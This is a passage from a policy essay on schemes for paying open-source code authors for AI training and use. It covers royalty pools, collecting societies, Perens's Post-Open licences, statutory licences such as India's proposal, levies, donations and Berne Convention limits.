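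A fee set as a share of revenue is fair to small AI companies in principle, since a start-up with no income owes nothing, but they would still have to keep logs, file reports and pass an audit. McAfee also warns that billing every inference like a card payment would overload systems, and that licence checks could slow the product down. Billing monthly totals solves the first problem, and a revenue threshold would spare the smallest companies the paperwork.

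### Code that is already free

The main objection to a compulsory royalty for each output is that an AI company could refuse to pay and go on using the code under its open-source licence. This objection is much weaker against a pool like the one in the Koren proposal, because the code stays under the MIT License. Anyone may still copy it for free, and a company that pays nothing breaks no licence. Payments are in effect regular donations calculated by a formula. Companies can therefore decline to take part, and a company that joins alone takes on a cost that its rivals avoid. Whitacre quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that payments can ever reach a level that people accept as enough "unless it is forced, taxed".

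### Models that run locally

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as StarCoder2 and run it on their own computer. A model run this way has no subscription revenue to share, and no company receives a log of what it does. A July 2026 article by Glyn Moody, listed in Techdirt's *Open source stories*, discusses how local models make copyright enforcement harder. They also make it harder to enforce a fee that relies on reporting. If the fee becomes large, heavy users have a reason to switch to local models.

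Some use would remain visible. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers have revenue and logs. A local agent also has to download the date library before using it, usually from a public registry. *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* proposes that registries bill companies for supplying packages, as commercial suppliers such as JFrog and Docker already do. The registries would automatically pass part of the money to maintainers.

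Such a charge would cover packages that people choose as well as those an agent chooses, so it would be a fee for open source in general and not for AI. The licence is again the weak point, because it lets anyone set up a free mirror. Companies also often keep their own copies of the packages they use, so a registry may record one download for a thousand projects. The registry would have to sell something that a mirror doesn't offer, such as security checks or guaranteed service, and charge by the size of the customer.

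## Collective and government-set payment schemes

Charging a fee for each output requires a record of every use. Songwriters have long earned money without complete records through collecting societies, which license their members' works together, collect the fees and share them out. A pub that plays recorded music buys a blanket licence covering every work the society represents, rather than negotiating with each songwriter, and the society decides how to divide the fee.

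ASCAP, an American music rights society with 1.1 million members, collected $1.945 billion in 2025 and paid out $1.759 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025* (2026). The payout averages about $1,600 a member. ASCAP puts its overheads at 10%.

### How a society divides a blanket fee

PRS for Music's *PRS Distribution Policy Guide* sets out how the British society for songwriters and music publishers works out who gets the money. It uses three methods, in order of preference:

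- a census, which counts every performance;
- a sample of actual performances, where a full count would cost too much;
- an analogy, which borrows figures from a similar use, mostly for recorded music playing in the background.

Suppose a radio station pays £100,000 for a year's blanket licence and the society keeps 10% for its costs. The society assigns points to each broadcast of a song. If the year's broadcasts total 3 million points, each point is worth 3p, and a song with 500 points earns £15. PRS for Music holds payments to British members until they reach £30, although it lowers the threshold to £1 once a year.

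A society for code could use the same methods. An auditor could count the packages in a sample of coding agents' sessions, or use download figures as a proxy. Both would avoid most of the logging that a fee per output requires, but sampling would be unreliable for little-used code. If agents use a library in one session in 100,000 and the auditor samples 10,000 sessions, the library has a 90% chance of not appearing. If it appears once, it gets ten times its proper share.

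The bigger problem is that a collecting society would need to sell a permission that AI companies don't already have. A pub pays for music because playing it without permission infringes copyright, but the MIT License already lets AI companies copy code for free.

### Bruce Perens's Post-Open licences

Perens proposes a new kind of licence, Post-Open, for a shared collection of software that most people could use at no charge and large companies would pay for. Slashdot's *Bruce Perens Emits Draft Post-Open Zero Cost License* reports that he modelled the scheme on ASCAP and wanted a non-profit body to run it.

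Post Open has two main documents, a zero-cost licence for individuals and small businesses, first drafted in March 2024, and a contract for companies that would pay. The *Post-Open Paid Contract* (2024) would charge companies 1% of their annual revenue once it passes $5 million. A company that grew from $4.9 million to $5.1 million would go from owing nothing to owing $51,000. In a later interview with Slashdot, Perens instead described a rate that rises with revenue and never exceeds 1%. Companies that put the software in a paid product, or want to keep their changes private, would also have to pay.

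One payment covers everything in the collection, so nobody has to price each program. Each company would send its payment and a yearly report of its usage to an outside accounting firm, which would pass on only totals. The company's name would be public, but the amount it paid would not.

The flat percentage makes Post-Open hard to start. As one Slashdot reader complained, an aircraft maker that wants one small program would owe the same 1% as a company that uses a thousand. The price might look reasonable once the collection included much of the software a company needs. Until then, most companies would do better to use an open-source alternative or an older open-source version of the same program.

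According to Post-Open's website, today's largest companies may never join. The site put IBM's fee at $60 million a year, but an LWN reader pointed out that this assumed revenue of $6 billion, about a tenth of the actual figure, so the fee would be around $600 million. Perens hopes instead that small companies will build on the software and start paying as they grow.

### Post-Open and AI

The draft zero-cost licence sets a condition on AI training, although news reports described it as forbidding training. Perens wrote in May 2024, in the mailing-list thread where Sado discussed Japanese law, that people could train a model on the software if the model carried the same licence. This condition is close to the contextual copyleft proposal and has the same weakness where training is fair use.

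Paying might not remove the condition, because the 2024 contract doesn't include training a closed model among the extra rights that companies would buy. Those rights are offering the software as a service, selling devices that contain it, and modifying it. An AI company that wanted to pay Post-Open for training would need a separate agreement.

Post-Open also tries to keep AI-written code out. Its draft contributor agreement (Post Open, 2025) forbids contributors from using AI tools, even for bug reports. If a project already contains generated code when its author joins, the author must label that code, and nobody is paid for it. Maintainers who use coding agents would have to change how they work before they could be paid.

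### How Post-Open would pay contributors

Perens's plan would allocate money to each program according to how much paying companies use it, then divide that money among the people who wrote the program. Git's record of who changed each line would be used to work out each person's share. The European Commission's *Annex C Non Functional Sustainability* (2022) describes an earlier version that would also have tracked how much of each person's code remained in a given release.

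Suppose the date library from earlier earns $600 a year and its maintainer wrote 70% of the code. The maintainer gets $420, and 60 other contributors share $180, or $3 each. Line counts are also easy to distort, since someone who reformats a file can appear to have written every line. The 2025 draft says the formula is still in development, and Perens told Slashdot that the software to run it hadn't been written.

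Contributors could direct their share to an employer or a charity. But they would have to prove their identity and let the administrators investigate them, partly to stop attackers from planting back doors. That would exclude programmers who work under a pseudonym for their own safety. If the administrators couldn't reach a contributor for three years, they would no longer owe that person anything. The administrators could also hold back up to half of gross revenue as a reserve.

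Code licensed only under the GPL can't join the collection, because the GPL's requirement to share source code conflicts with Post-Open's terms. Everyone who holds copyright in the code would have to agree to release it under both licences.

No company appears to have paid for a Post-Open licence, and the latest draft of the contributors' agreement appears to date from January 2025. FOSS Force's *Is Bruce Perens' Post Open License Necessary?* describes the reaction as muted. It quotes Krzysztof Siewicz, the FSF's licensing manager, who worries that the scheme would let companies pay to avoid respecting users' freedom. Siewicz prefers the idea of a collecting society, and suggests that a state could guarantee software freedom by law and pay authors through a statutory scheme.

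### Statutory licences

A statutory licence lets anyone use a work on terms set by law, without the author's permission. Users must pay, and a public body usually sets the rate. The United States has had such a licence for songs since 1909, when Congress let companies make recordings of a published song without the songwriter's consent. A board of three judges, the Copyright Royalty Board, now sets the rates, including what services such as Spotify pay songwriters and publishers for streams.

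A statutory licence solves the problem of reaching millions of owners, which is severe for public code. However, open-source authors have already given permission to copy, so the licence would add only the payment, and the board would struggle to find the right price. Under American law, the board sets song royalties by estimating what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree to. By that standard, the evidence suggests a price of zero for a library under the MIT License, which already permits copying free of charge.

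The U.S. Copyright Office also disfavours statutory licences except "in exceptional cases, when the marketplace is incapable of working", a position it repeats in its *Letter on issues related to performing rights organizations*.

### India's proposal

India has the most developed plan for a statutory licence for AI training. An eight-member committee that began work in April 2025 found text-and-data-mining exceptions, voluntary licensing and extended collective licensing unsuitable, according to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*. Under extended collective licensing, a society that represents many owners can also license the works of owners who aren't members, usually unless those owners object.

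A working paper that India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published on 8 December 2025 proposes giving AI developers the right to train on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, 2025). Developers would pay a percentage of their AI revenue, fixed by the government, and copyright owners could not opt out (Plagiarism Today, *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?*).

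A new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties and work through one society for each type of work. Himani Pande, a senior official in the department, said the collective would ask for payment only once a company commercialised its model, LexisNexis reports. The duty to pay would also cover models that companies have already trained, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*.

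Indian law treats computer programs as literary works, so a licence covering all copyrighted works would include public code unless Parliament excluded it. But India appears to have no collecting society for programmers, so someone would have to create one before programmers could claim a share.

The plan would pay programmers but take away their control over training on their code. A maintainer's no-training clause would have no effect on AI developers who used the licence, and a copyleft author couldn't demand an open model in return. Authors could still object if a model gave users a close copy of their code, because the licence covers only training.

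Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, objects that the committee designed a remedy without first establishing that training breaks Indian law. The objection is strong if the payment is compensation for infringement. A legislature can also create a right to payment for a use that was previously lawful, but it must then justify the charge on other grounds, such as the effect on authors' incomes.

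The department planned a second paper, on who owns AI-generated works, and then an amendment to the Copyright Act. No such amendment appears to have become law by December 2026, so no AI company owes anything under the scheme.

### Levies on devices and services

A levy adds a charge to something people buy. Germany introduced one in 1965, when home tape recorders made it impossible to license every copy. Manufacturers and importers pay a fee on each device, and collecting societies share the money among copyright owners. Many European countries now have similar levies on products such as phones, hard drives or blank discs to compensate for private copying.

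Software rightsholders receive nothing from private copying levies. The EU's exception for private copying doesn't cover computer programs, which fall under a separate directive, so there is no lawful private copying of programs to compensate for. A levy for coding models would need new legislation.

In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case brought by VG Wort, a German society for writers, that an owner's permission to copy doesn't affect the compensation due under a levy. If legislators applied the same rule to training, authors who used the MIT License could still receive a share. But European levies are meant to make up for harm to owners, and an author who gives code away would have trouble showing much harm from a copy made for training.

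In another 2013 ruling, the Court of Justice allowed Austria to give half of its levy money to social and cultural institutions for authors, as long as the institutions really benefited the people entitled to compensation. A levy for code could similarly pay for shared services, such as security reviews, without anyone having to find every author.

It is difficult to choose what to charge. A percentage of subscription income would miss people who run a model on their own computer. A levy on powerful graphics chips would reach them, but gamers and weather forecasters would pay too. Rufus Pollock, who founded the Open Knowledge Foundation, has suggested funding music from other sources, including general taxes, a charge on internet subscriptions and taxes on online advertising. His plan, which the European Commission study also covers, would replace copyright with a right to payment, so that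 anyone could use and adapt any published work.

### The UK and the European Parliament

The UK government has not chosen a payment scheme. In December 2024 it preferred to let developers train on copyrighted works unless owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and in a March 2026 report the government said it no longer had a preferred option. UK copyright protects programs as literary works, so a future scheme could include code, but the debate has mostly been about music, books, film and news.

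According to Plagiarism Today, a December 2025 study for the European Parliament recommended a compulsory licence, on the grounds that a broad exception would weaken incentives to create and voluntary licensing would cost too much. In March 2026, however, the Parliament passed a resolution that rejected a global licence permitting AI training for a flat-rate payment. It called for fair pay and more disclosure, and asked the European Commission to examine payment for past use.

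The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which would have to propose any new law. It focuses on the press and the cultural industries and doesn't set up a scheme for code. The text-and-data-mining exception, which covers programs, therefore still governs commercial training in the EU.

### Money that already reaches open source

Whitacre divides open source funding into business income, "social validation" and taxation. Social validation depends on companies wanting to be seen contributing, as in the Open Source Pledge, whose members promise at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ.

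AI companies have made some sizeable donations. In January 2026 the Python Software Foundation announced $1.5 million from Anthropic over two years. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of this money is for security, which the donors need because their products depend on the software. The two gifts total $14 million, about an eighth of the $120 million a year that the hypothetical 5% pool in the previous section would raise.

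Donations avoid nearly every difficulty in this section, because the donor picks a foundation and nobody has to trace whose code a model used. But donors decide who gets the money, and they can stop giving. Some projects that support large parts of the web still have to raise money. The PHP Foundation, which pays people to maintain the PHP programming language, has a fundraising target of more than $700,000 a year, according to the newsletter OSS Funded (2026).

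Governments can also pay for public code without a copyright scheme. OSS Funded reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund is putting more than €1.2 million into KDE, a desktop environment for Linux, over 2026 and 2027. The money is for maintenance and doesn't depend on proving that anybody trained on KDE's code.

### Finding and paying millions of authors

Music has far better ownership records than code, but its collecting societies still can't match all royalties to the right people. The MLC, which runs the US statutory licence for streamed songs, matched nearly 84% of the royalties for November 2025 to registered songs, according to its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). Songwriters and publishers have a strong reason to register, while most programmers have never registered anything and many are known only by a username.

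The payments might be too small to persuade them to start. Suppose AI companies earned $10 billion a year from coding tools and paid 2% of it to code authors. After 10% for administration, $180 million would remain. An equal split among the 10.3 million GitHub repositories with at least one star would give each about $17. Plagiarism Today makes the same objection to compulsory licences in general. Dividing the money by use would instead favour popular projects, as in the pool described earlier.

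Paying projects instead of people would be cheaper. A society could send the date library's $600 to the project's account or to a foundation and let the contributors decide how to split it. This does not work when a project has no account, or when its contributors disagree or work for a company that owns their code.

Some authors have also given up the right to collect royalties. Creative Commons licences such as CC BY-SA 4.0, which covers recent answers on Stack Overflow, waive royalties from voluntary schemes, and from statutory ones where the law allows a waiver. The MIT License has no such clause, so legislators would have to decide whether its words "free of charge" also waive royalties.

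Money is a poor substitute for what many of these authors asked for. A collecting society could give them some credit by publishing the names of the projects it pays, but this wouldn't put the notice back on a copied function or give copyleft authors an open model. If a statutory licence replaced their right to set conditions, they might be worse off than under a law that required permission. The legislature could avoid this by letting authors choose between payment and their existing licence, but then AI companies would again have to know which code was whose.

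### Treaty limits on compulsory licences

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, limits the exceptions countries may make to authors' control over copying. An exception must apply only in "certain special cases", must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property has a similar test and also requires members to protect computer programs as literary works.

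Payment helps a country meet the last condition, because a fair fee reduces the harm. It helps less with the first, which requires a special case. In 2000 a WTO panel found that an American exemption for music in bars and shops failed the test, partly because it covered most of the country's bars and restaurants. A licence that let every AI company train on every kind of work would be hard to call a special case. A narrower licence for public code would have a better chance, especially if the code's authors already allowed copying.

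Berne also requires countries to treat foreign authors no worse than their own and forbids them to make copyright depend on registration. India would therefore have to offer foreign programmers the same payments, and most of the public code that models train on was probably written outside India. India could still ask authors to register before paying them, as music societies do, but critics could argue that limiting payment to registered authors is a formality of the kind Berne forbids.

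### What the charges would do to new AI companies

A blanket licence could help start-ups compete with large AI companies, which can afford to hire lawyers and negotiate with publishers. A statutory licence gives everyone the same access at the same rate. India's plan to charge only once a model earns money would also spare university groups and early-stage companies from paying up front.

Past use is a bigger risk for start-ups. A start-up that trained its model before the law changed might owe royalties it never included in its prices. AI companies can have high revenue and still lose money, so a royalty charged as a percentage of revenue may be harder on a start-up than on a rival with other profitable businesses. Legislators could exempt the first few million dollars of every company's revenue, which would also avoid the sudden jump in what companies owe under Post-Open's 2024 contract.

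Open-weight models complicate the question of who pays. A small laboratory that publishes its weights for free has no revenue, so it owes nothing under a revenue-based scheme, while a cloud company that didn't train the model earns money by selling access to it. If the law charges only the company that trained the model, companies could avoid the royalty by having one firm train it and another sell access. If the law charges whoever sells access, even small hosting companies need to know which models the licence covers.
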